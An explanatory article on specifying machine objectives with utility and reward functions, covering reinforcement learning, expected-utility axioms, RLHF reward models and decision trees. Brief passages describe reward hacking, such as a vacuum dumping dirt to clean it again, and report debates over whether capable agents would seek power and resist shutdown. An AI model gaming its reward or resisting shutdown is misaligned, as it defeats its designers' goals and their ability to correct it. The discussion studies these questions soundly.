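# Specifying machine objectives with utility and reward functions, and learning from delayed rewards

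## How a machine's purpose is written as numbers

A machine that chooses its own actions needs its purpose in a form it can compute with. In artificial intelligence, that form is usually a number for the machine to maximize, which designers define with either a utility function or a reward function. A utility function assigns a number to each whole outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the machine's score is the sum of those numbers. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that works with rewards. A system acts, receives rewards, and shifts towards the behaviour that produced more of them. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs for backgammon, chess and Go, and now use it on language models.

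Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in the United States) is small enough to show all the parts. Two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, one with crosses and one with noughts, and the first to get three in a row wins. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw.

### The vocabulary, on one game

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, applies the word to people, robots and software. The chapter says a pocket calculator could also be called an agent, but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. The agent in this example plays crosses and moves first.

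A state is a description of the situation at one step. In noughts and crosses, it consists of the marks on the board and whose turn it is. An action is a choice open to the agent, such as putting a cross in the centre. A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. The British researcher Donald Michie built a policy out of matchboxes. His machine, described in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963), had one box for each of the 287 essentially distinct positions that the opening player can meet. Each box held beads, with a different colour for each available move. To choose a move, the operator shook the box for the current position, tilted it and looked at which bead rolled to the front. The mix of beads in a box was the policy for that state.

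An episode is one run from a start to an end, so here it is one game. Number the squares 1 to 9, left to right from the top. Crosses opens at 1, noughts takes the centre at 5, crosses takes 6 and noughts takes 9:

```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | X
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | O
```

Crosses now takes 4, which threatens to complete the left-hand column at 7. Noughts blocks at 7, which happens to create two threats, at 3 and 8. Crosses can stop only one of them. It takes 3, and noughts takes 8 and wins.

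The outcome is the complete result of acting, which here is a finished game of noughts and crosses that crosses lost. A win usually scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and nothing is scored before the end. A reward is the number given for one step. Crosses made four moves in this game, and its rewards were 0, 0, 0 and −1. A reward that comes only when the episode ends, like the −1 here, is called a terminal reward.

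The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward. Designers often give later rewards less weight in the sum, which is called discounting. Without discounting, the return from the first move of the lost game is 0 + 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The return from the third move is 0 − 1 = −1, and the return from the last is −1. All four moves have the same return, although they were not equally bad.

The last term is the value function, which is the expected return from each state under a given policy. The same state can have different values under different policies, even when the rules and rewards stay the same. Suppose that both players start from the empty board and choose their squares at random. A counting argument in the NSA's *May 2018 Puzzle Periodical* (2018), a puzzle series from the US intelligence agency, gives the chance of a draw. Players can fill the nine squares in 362,880 different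 orders. Sixteen full boards contain no line of three, and each can arise in 2,880 orders, so 46,080 games, or about 13%, are draws. Michie noticed in simulated random games that the opening player wins about twice as often as the opponent. Together, these figures imply that crosses wins about 58% of random games and loses about 29%, so the empty board is worth roughly +0.29 to crosses. Between two perfect players, it is worth exactly 0.

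### Why a number, and not an instruction

It would be simpler to tell the machine to win. The board above shows why that isn't enough.

On the third turn, crosses chose square 4, but square 3 was also open. A cross there also threatens to win, by completing the top row at square 2. If the opponent overlooks either threat, crosses wins. If the opponent blocks, crosses loses after square 4 but can draw after square 3 by playing square 8. So when the opponent is equally likely to miss either threat, the two squares win equally often, and a sensible player would choose square 3 to avoid the losses. A machine told only to win has no reason to prefer square 3, because its instructions don't distinguish a draw from a loss.

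That case has an obvious right answer. Suppose instead that this opponent overlooks the threat in the column half the time but the threat in the row only one time in ten. Square 3 now gives a 10% chance of a win and a 90% chance of a draw, while square 4 gives a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of a loss. The better move depends on how much worse a loss is than a draw, which nobody can work out from the board. Somebody has to decide, and a set of scores records that decision compactly. The table gives the average score of each move, with each result weighted by its probability. When the scores are utilities, this average is called the expected utility.

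| Score for win, draw, loss | Average for square 3 | Average for square 4 | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3, 1, −1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3 |
| +1, 0, −1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3 |

The top row expresses the instruction "win" as numbers, and the second is the points system of most football leagues. Both favour the gamble. The third row is the same as the second except that it subtracts one point for a loss, which makes the cautious move the better choice. Michie used the third row's scores in the first tournament of the matchbox machine, adding three beads to each box in play after a win, adding one after a draw, and removing one after a defeat.

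The same gap exists outside games. *Intelligent Agents* uses the example of an automated taxi. Many routes reach the destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others, and a goal alone only distinguishes routes that arrive from those that don't. The chapter describes two situations where a goal fails but a utility function still works. In the first, aims conflict, as speed does with safety, and the function specifies the tradeoff between them. In the second, the agent has several aims and can't be sure of achieving any of them, so it has to weigh the chance of success against how much each aim matters.

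A designer who writes a purpose as a number also settles questions they never thought about. Suppose they score a cleaning robot by the average cleanliness of the floor. One robot does a mediocre job all day, while another cleans energetically and then takes long breaks. If their averages match, the designer has rated them equally good, perhaps without meaning to.

### Four things that people confuse

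Much of the confusion in this subject comes from using one word for several different things. Four of them need to stay apart.

| | What it applies to | In noughts and crosses | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | The world, often vaguely | "A program that plays well" | People have it in mind, seldom in full detail |
| Utility | A whole outcome | Win +1, draw 0, loss −1 | People write it |
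| Reward | A single step | 0 until the last move, then +1, 0 or −1 | People write it |
| Value | A state, under a policy | About +0.29 for the empty board in random play | The machine estimates it from experience |

The most trouble comes from the gap between what designers want and what the written number measures. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A machine that maximises this number well will clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again. Scoring highly on the written reward without doing what the designer wanted is called reward hacking. Russell and Norvig suggest a different score, such as a point for each clean square at each time step. As a general rule, *Intelligent Agents* advises designers to score the result they want in the world rather than the behaviour they expect to produce it.

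Utility and reward are easy to confuse in noughts and crosses because the only nonzero reward arrives with the outcome. They differ once a designer adds a reward during the game. Suppose crosses receives an extra 0.3 for taking the centre square. The designer still regards all draws as equal, so the utilities are unchanged. But a draw with the centre now has a return of 0.3 and a draw without it has a return of 0, so the learner will treat the first as better.

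Reward is also what the agent receives at this step, while value is a forecast of the rewards still to come. Against the opponent who is bad at columns, crosses receives a reward of 0 for taking square 3, as it does for every move before the end, but the resulting position has a value of +0.1. Michie found early on that forecasts matter. A draw had a fixed score of 0, but it seemed obvious to him that a draw should count as a success for a machine that usually loses and as a failure for one that usually wins. He left the score unchanged but had his program judge each result against the average of the machine's past results.

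The split between what people write and what the machine learns is clearest in board games. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, a forum post from the AI company Conjecture, points out that in chess and Go the utility is known and easy to compute: win the game. A program still needs a way to judge the positions before the end. For Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, people wrote that judgement by hand, as rules of thumb about piece counts and position. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, a neural network learned it. Utility and value are easily confused, and the post calls Deep Blue's rules a "utility function". They were estimates of value, since IBM wanted extra pawns only as a means to winning.

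Outside games, the distinction is less clear. The post mainly argues that nobody can write down the whole utility function for complicated real-world goals, so a machine will have to learn that as well, from examples scored by people or the surroundings. Its author admits to having no proof of this. Even if this is right, the preferences still have to come from somewhere. A chess program may observe that it has checkmated its opponent, but as *Intelligent Agents* notes, nothing in the observation marks checkmate as good. That requires a standard from outside the agent, which the agent must not be able to alter to suit its own behaviour.

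In the textbook, a utility function is something an agent can store and consult. A commenter under the Conjecture post instead treats it as an observer's summary of the trade-offs an agent ends up making, and reserves the word "goal" for a part of the agent's own plans. On that view, rewards shape a system during training, but what the trained system aims at is a separate factual question. A reward of +1 for winning does not guarantee that the trained system will aim to win.

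### Feedback at the end, decisions at the beginning

Once the scores are set, the learner still has to use a single number at the end of the game to improve its moves at the start. The computer scientist Michael Littman ran into this problem as a college student in the mid to late 1980s, as he recounts in an October 2026 interview, *From teaching machines to teaching people* (Scallan, 2026). Most machine learning at the time was supervised, meaning that the system learned from examples labelled with the right answer. Littman was more interested in getting a machine to behave, so he wrote his own learner for noughts and crosses, a game small enough for his home computer. To do this, he had to ask what feedback means and how to use feedback at the end of a game to work out what you should have done at the beginning. He did not know the problem had a name until 1988, when a colleague, David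 Ackley, told him that it was called reinforcement learning and that Rich Sutton had just published a paper on it.

Working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward is called credit assignment, and the lost game from earlier shows why it is hard. Crosses made four moves and received the rewards 0, 0, 0, −1. In 1963 Michie had proposed, partly from observations of animals, that the more recent a choice is, the greater its probable share of responsibility for the result. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it gives the wrong answer for this game. The first two moves were sound, and the mistake was the third, at square 4. It left crosses with two threats to stop and only one move to do it, so every choice on the last turn lost against an opponent who could see a winning square. The rewards don't single out the third move, and a learner can work out which moves mattered only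 by comparing many games.

Nearly forty years later, Littman told Scallan that the problem still does not feel solved to him. He said neural networks have made it more solved in practice but no better understood, and they need an exhausting amount of data. He thinks the approach works well in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and training can use the result, and much less well for a robot finding its way around a house. This is partly because checking another proof takes little effort, while the robot has to learn from slow experience full of special cases.

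Credit assignment is part of training, which comes fairly late in the process. Before training, someone has to state which outcomes are better than others, including awkward comparisons such as a certain draw against an even chance of winning or losing. They then have to turn those preferences into numbers, and the numbers into rewards that a machine can collect step by step. Testing comes after training and has to check the system's behavior as well as its score, because a system that has mastered the wrong numbers will score just as well as one that has mastered the right ones.

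## Turning preferences into a utility function

Suppose the designer of a parcel-delivery robot prefers a parcel that arrives on time to a late one, and a late one to a broken one. This ranking doesn't determine which risks are worth taking, such as whether the robot should race over kerbs to be on time. The designer therefore has to rank gambles as well as outcomes. Decision theorists call these gambles lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

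### The four axioms and the theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose ranking of lotteries obeys four rules, or axioms, is ranking them by expected utility, knowingly or not. The table follows the version of the axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). X ≽ Y means X is at least as good as Y, and X ~ Y means they are equally good. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and otherwise gives Z.

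| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two lotteries can be compared | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both) |
| Transitivity | The comparisons form a consistent order | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing the same thing into both lotteries doesn't change which is better | X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p above 0 |
| Continuity | Anything between X and Z is exactly as good as some gamble between them | If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then Y ~ pX + (1 − p)Z for some p from 0 to 1 |

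Independence is the least obvious of these. Suppose the designer prefers the quiet road to the fast road, then learns there is a 30% chance that the customer will cancel before the robot sets off. A cancellation would be the same whichever road the robot was going to take, so the designer should still prefer the quiet road. Continuity requires that some gamble between an on-time delivery and a broken parcel be exactly as good as a late delivery.

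The theorem is that a ranking obeys all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least as high as that of Y. For a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

```
EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)
```

The proof shows how to construct u. The best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its score is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. For example, if a late delivery is as good as an 80% chance of an on-time delivery and a 20% chance of a broken one, it scores 0.8.

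Suppose a route has a 50% chance of on time, a 40% chance of late and a 10% chance of broken. By independence, replacing "late" with its equivalent gamble, an 80% chance of on time and a 20% chance of broken, makes the route neither better nor worse. The 40% chance of late becomes a 32% chance of on time and an 8% chance of broken, so the whole route is as good as an 82% chance of on time and an 18% chance of broken. The route's expected utility is also 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.82. Every other lottery can be reduced in the same way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, where the chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility. A larger chance of the best outcome is better, so ranking lotteries by expected utility puts them in order of preference.

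The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change any comparison between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes. The robot's scores of 1, 0.8 and 0 could equally be 10, 6 and −10, so calling on time "1.25 times as good" as late is meaningless. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they stay the same, and on both scales the drop from late to broken is four times the drop from on time to late.

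Because of this freedom, Michie's noughts and crosses scores of 3, 1 and −1 for a win, draw and loss represent the same preferences as the usual +1, 0 and −1. Doubling the usual scores and adding 1 gives Michie's. The football scores of 3, 1 and 0 represent different preferences, which is why they favoured the gamble. The same freedom makes it hard to add two people's utilities, because the theorem doesn't fix the size of one person's unit relative to the other's.

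### Interviewing the designer

The recipe can also be used to interview a designer. On time is assigned a utility of 1 and broken a utility of 0. The designer then chooses between a certain late delivery and a gamble whose only outcomes are on time and broken. When the chance of on time is 50% or 70%, the designer takes the late delivery. At 90%, the designer takes the gamble. At 80%, the designer has no preference, so late has a utility of 0.8.

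Each further outcome needs one such search, and the designer can cross-check the results. Suppose the designer is indifferent between having the parcel returned to the depot and a gamble with a 40% chance of on time and a 60% chance of broken. Returned then scores 0.4. Since late scores 0.8, a gamble with a 50% chance of late and a 50% chance of broken also has an expected utility of 0.4, so the designer should be indifferent between that gamble and a return to the depot. If not, either one of the answers was careless or the designer's preferences break an axiom.

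Outcomes worse than a broken parcel get negative utilities. Asked about injuring a pedestrian, the designer might say that a broken parcel is as good as a 99.9% chance of an on-time delivery and a 0.1% chance of an injury. That gives 0 = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × u(injury), so u(injury) = −999. With this utility, the robot will accept up to a 1 in 5,000 chance of injuring somebody to be on time instead of late, since 1 − 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.8, the utility of a late delivery. Few designers would accept that risk. People find it hard to tell one chance in a thousand from one in a million, and the utilities of rare disasters depend on that distinction, so it is worth working out which risks a machine would take before giving it the numbers.

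### Fitting utilities to many noisy answers

People also give different answers on different days, and different people disagree. The usual remedy is to collect many comparisons and fit utilities to the whole set, allowing for mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model of error in machine learning, known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. With only two options, the model becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have long used to rank competitors from the results of paired contests:

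```
P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(A) − u(B))))
```

Suppose that late is worth 0.8 and β is 5. A gamble with a 60% chance of on time and a 40% chance of broken is worth 0.6. The difference is 0.2, and 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the probability that a person chooses late over the gamble is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

Fitting reverses this calculation to estimate β and u(late) from observed choices. Suppose 73 out of 100 dispatchers choose late over that gamble, and 38 out of 100 choose late over a better gamble with a 90% chance of on time. The logarithm of the odds is ln(73/27) = 0.99 in the first case and ln(38/62) = −0.49 in the second. So β × (u(late) − 0.6) = 0.99 and β × (u(late) − 0.9) = −0.49. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a β of about 4.9, and substituting that back gives a u(late) of about 0.80, without anyone having to find the exact point of indifference.

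Developers of language models use the same formula to build reward models. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the network so that the formula, with β set to 1, gives a high probability to their choices. If the network scores two responses at 2.0 and 1.0, the formula predicts that 73% of people will pick the first. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they pick the other, so choices that contradict the scores change them more. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A variant called direct preference optimization skips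 the separate network and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, it also assumes that a reward or utility function describes what people prefer.

Unlike the robot's designer in the interview, the raters usually compare two finished responses and never see a lottery. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how often people agree, not how much risk they would accept. If 99% of raters prefer the response without a spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6. If only 60% notice that a response contains dangerous medical advice, the gap is 0.4. A system that maximises the average score will treat the spelling mistake as the more serious problem.

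Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that human errors aren't random noise, since people respond to how a question is framed and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. They add that choices alone can't distinguish a person who pursues their preferences from one who systematically acts against them. They conclude that learning rewards this way suits little besides narrow tasks where people are willing to measure everything on a single scale. Since about 2025, developers have relied less on reward models for mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the final answer. They still use reward models for qualities that are harder to check, such as whether a response is helpful or well written.

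### Choices that no utility function fits

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that cause trouble for independence. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
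| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Most people also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both. Since the zero point is free, let u($0) = 0. Preferring A to B means that

u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), so 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m).

Preferring D to C means that 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m), which is the opposite. The table shows why. On tickets 12–100, A gives the same prize as B, and C gives the same prize as D. Without that column, the two choices are identical.

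One way to defend expected utility is to describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing in lottery B is worse than getting nothing in D, because it comes with the regret of having turned down a certain million. If "$0 with regret" is a separate outcome with its own utility, the contradiction disappears. But this risks making the theory empty, since a sufficiently fine description of the outcomes can make almost any choice consistent with it.

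The other way is to accept the choices and change the formula. In risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the chance, and the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. Lottery A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent prefers A. D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so it prefers D. A machine could compute this as easily as an average, so a designer who needs a computable goal doesn't have to accept independence for that reason alone.

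The Allais pattern also matters for the interview, because every question about lateness compared a certain outcome with a gamble. A designer who finds certainty attractive will score late too highly. To test for this, the interviewer can offer a choice between a 25% chance of late and a 20% chance of on time, with a broken parcel otherwise in both cases. If late is worth 0.8, both options have an expected utility of 0.2 and the designer should be indifferent. A designer who strongly prefers the 20% chance has shown the Allais pattern, which makes the 0.8 suspect.

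Continuity has critics as well. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any chance of sudden death, however small, for the second bar. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over a robot's other tasks, so that no amount of useful work could justify evading a shutdown. Mathematically, this is a lexicographic utility, which compares options on the most important score and uses the next score only to break a tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

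The drawback is that ties on the first score may hardly ever happen. If one route makes obeying a shutdown even a trillionth more likely than another, the robot has to take it, however many parcels it breaks on the way. Gustafsson makes a similar complaint about people with such preferences, who will pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in their chances. A designer could have the robot ignore very small differences, but would then have to set a threshold, which brings back a version of the exchange rate that the absolute priority was meant to avoid.

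### Options that nobody can rank

A machine can choose between two options without having ranked them, so the fact that it always has to do something doesn't show that its preferences are complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person choosing between a career in the military and a career as a priest, who prefers neither. If the person considered the two equally good, a slightly higher salary in the military would make them prefer it. Often it doesn't, so the person isn't indifferent either.

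Philosophers disagree about such cases. Some think that one career really is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and the person just can't tell. Others think that "better" is too vague to give an answer, or that the options can't be compared at all. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, parity, in which two options are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. If the person merely lacks information, the designer of a machine can treat the missing ranking as one more uncertainty and average over it, but if no ranking exists, any single number the designer assigns is made up.

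Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to develop utility theory without completeness. The agent has a set of utility functions instead of one, and prefers one option to another only when every function in the set assigns the first a higher utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to an agent's whole history, then adds another axiom to get summed rewards. It cites Aumann's version as an alternative.

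A committee still needs a rule for making decisions. Suppose one member of the delivery robot's committee ranks three routes, from best to worst, as fast, middling, slow, and the other ranks them in the reverse order. Aumann suggests allowing any option unless all members prefer the same alternative to it, which allows all three routes. A stricter rule allows only options that some member ranks top, which excludes the middling route. So a designer who gives up completeness still faces hard decisions, some of which are now about the rule instead of the scores.

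### Must a capable agent obey the axioms?

The best-known argument for the axioms is that breaking them costs money. Gustafsson describes a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays much more. The dean offers the full professorship, then charges $20 for each of three swaps, first to the assistant post, then to the associate post, and then back to the full professorship. The professor ends up with the original offer and $60 less. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

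A professor with foresight would see this coming, so Gustafsson gives a version that works anyway. The dean announces the whole plan in advance. For $20, the dean will go away and leave the professor with the full professorship. If the professor doesn't pay, the dean will offer to swap the full professorship for the associate post, and if the professor refuses, for the assistant post. Reasoning backwards, the professor sees that they would accept the assistant post at the last offer. The offer before it is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the professor would choose the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, and the professor prefers the latter. So the professor pays $20 to keep the full professorship, which they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

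Gustafsson builds similar traps for agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, including one for people with Allais's preferences, as well as the near-trap for continuity described above. Many writers on AI safety have used such arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. They reason that a capable agent won't throw away things it values, so it will end up maximising expected utility, and will then probably seek power and resist being switched off.

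In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the mathematics doesn't support the prediction. Thornley finds that none of the results people cite proves that an agent must either maximise expected utility or pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes the axioms and doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies but assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments are about losses, but they rest on assumptions that may be false.

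Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms depend on it. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. If it starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, it loses a dollar. But it didn't have to make the second swap, since it didn't prefer the egg to the album. *Absolutist AI* (2023) makes the same point, that agents with incomplete preferences may pursue dominated strategies but don't have to. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy keeps the album, and if it knows which trades are coming, it never has to act against its preferences.

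A commenter on the post replied that Thornley was using an oddly narrow definition. The commenter proved a small theorem that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cycles in its preferences, so avoiding losses does constrain what an agent can prefer. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that having no cycles is much weaker than maximising expected utility. By the end, they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

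Gustafsson's book gives a more substantial reply, describing a longer series of offers that makes an agent with incomplete preferences pay at the first step. The argument assumes that only the options still open should affect a choice. By the time the agent is choosing between the album and the egg, the dollar is gone either way, so on this assumption it should not affect the choice. Gustafsson grants that a policy like Thornley's would block this trap if rationality required it, but sees nothing irrational in abandoning the policy at the last moment. That may be right about rationality, but it is much less persuasive as a prediction about machines, because a programmer can build one that remembers what it has turned down.

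John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent would still have a reason to complete its preferences. They imagine two people sharing a pizza, each with a veto over any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first ranks anchovy above both and the second ranks it below both. The second person vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and the first vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though both would prefer the result of swapping to anchovy and then to pepperoni. If each agrees in advance to give up a veto with a carefully chosen probability, they will have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both gain from this agreement, which gives the pair a complete ranking.

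In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley answers that the loss comes from looking only one swap ahead. An agent that knows it can go on to get pepperoni will accept the anchovy without completing its preferences. Wentworth replies that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley then treats the unknown future offer as a lottery and argues that the agent can still avoid dominated strategies. But Thornley concedes a serious limitation, which is that an agent with a gap in its preferences may not object to someone filling it, so the gap might not last. This matters to Thornley because incomplete preferences are part of a plan for building AI that doesn't resist being switched off.

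The replies do not refute Thornley's narrow claim that no known theorem shows that a capable agent must maximise expected utility. They do show pressures in that direction, especially when a designer or training process with foresight shapes an agent that has little foresight of its own. How strong those pressures are in practice is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how closely the choices of language models fit a utility function. For a designer, the axioms are better seen as a standard to adopt or reject than as a description of how machines will behave. A designer who adopts them gets a single number to maximise but has to rank every option.

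### Where the probabilities come from

So far, the robot's designer has answered questions about gambles with known odds. Real robots also face uncertainties without known odds, such as whether a bridge on the route is open. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that these probabilities can also be derived from preferences. He replaced lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each way the world might be. For example, the act "take the bridge" leads to an on-time delivery if the bridge is open and a late one if it is closed.

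We can infer an agent's beliefs from the bets it prefers. Suppose the designer would rather win a prize if the bridge is open than win the same prize if it rains. Since the prize is the same, the designer must think an open bridge is more likely than rain. Comparing the bridge with events of known probability turns this ranking into a number. If the designer is indifferent between betting on the bridge and betting on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red, the designer's probability that the bridge is open is 70%. Savage's axioms make the urn unnecessary by allowing the agent to divide the world into ever smaller events and compare those. They include completeness, transitivity and a counterpart of independence called the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same result whenever it rains, the choice between them should depend only on what happens when it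 doesn't rain. An agent that obeys all of Savage's axioms acts as if it had exactly one set of probabilities, and utilities that are again unique except for their scale and zero point.

People break these axioms too. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black, which suggests that they think black has a probability below one third. But they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black's probability is above one third. They seem to be avoiding unknown odds. Both choices fit the rule of judging each bet by its lowest expected utility across all possible mixes of balls. If $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, red scores 1/3 and black scores 0, while "black or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red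 or yellow" scores 1/3. A robot that followed this rule would plan as if the bridge had the lowest probability of being open that the evidence allowed, so it would often take the long way round.

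## Choosing actions by expected utility

Once outcomes have utilities, choosing an action takes a short calculation. List the actions, then list each action's possible outcomes with their probabilities. Work out each action's expected utility, and take the action with the highest:

```
best action = the action a with the largest  Σ P(x | a) × u(x)
```

Here P(x | a) is the probability of outcome x if the agent takes action a, and the sum covers every outcome. *Simple Decisions* (2022), a chapter of a textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray, calls this rule the principle of maximum expected utility. If the agent's preferences obey the four axioms, the rule picks the lottery the agent prefers.

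Suppose the delivery robot has a choice of two roads. On time scores 1 and broken scores 0, as before.

| Road | On time | Late | Broken | Score if late = 0.8 | Score if late = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Slow | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.76 |

If arriving late has a utility of 0.8, the fast road has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.86 and the slow road has 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the robot takes the slow road. If arriving late has a utility of 0.6, it takes the fast road.

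### Which inputs deserve care

The roads have equal expected utility when 0.7 + 0.2u = 0.4 + 0.6u, so the break-even utility of a late delivery is 0.75. The designer's estimate of 0.8 is close to that, and questions that compare a certain outcome with a gamble can inflate the answer, so a second interview would be worthwhile. If the designer were sure that the true utility lay between 0.8 and 0.95, a more precise estimate would be unnecessary because it would not change the choice of road.

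Some probabilities matter more than others. Moving one percentage point from on time to broken lowers expected utility by 0.01, but moving it from on time to late lowers it by only 0.002. If the fast road breaks 8% of parcels instead of 10%, and the other 2% arrive on time, the two roads tie. On the slow road, the share of on-time deliveries would have to fall by ten points, from 40% to 30%, for them to tie. Test drives are therefore most useful for measuring breakages on the fast road. If a late delivery has a utility of 0.8, taking the wrong road loses only 0.02, a tenth of the difference between an on-time delivery and a late one.

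When an agent has several things to decide at once, it has to score the combinations. *One-Off Decisions*, from David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, has a delivery robot that might fall down some stairs. The chance of a fall is 20% on the short way and 1% on the long way. The robot can also wear pads, which soften a fall but add weight. On a scale from 0 to 100, the expected utilities are:

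| | Short way | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| Pads | 83 | 74.55 |
| No pads | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Pads help on the short route but hurt on the long one. A designer who assumed the long route when ruling out pads, and only then compared the routes, would choose the short route without pads and miss the best combination, which is the short route with pads.

### Several decisions in a row

So far the robot has made only one choice. Suppose the trouble on the fast road comes from roadworks, which block it 30% of the time. The figures above assumed that the robot would then climb the kerb, which makes the parcel late two times in three and breaks it one time in three. But the robot could turn down a side street instead. That makes the parcel late nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot has to return it to the depot, an outcome that scored 0.4 in the designer's interview.

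```
Slow road                                        0.88
Fast road
  70%  clear: on time                            1
  30%  roadworks, then choose:
         climb the kerb (2/3 late, 1/3 broken)   0.53
         turn off (9/10 late, 1/10 returned)     0.76
```

We can solve this decision tree by working backwards from the end. At the roadworks, turning off scores 0.76 and climbing the kerb scores 0.53, so the robot would turn off, and the decision there is worth 0.76. One step earlier, the fast road is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.928, which is more than the slow road's 0.88. Being able to turn off at the roadworks has changed the best first move from the slow road to the fast road.

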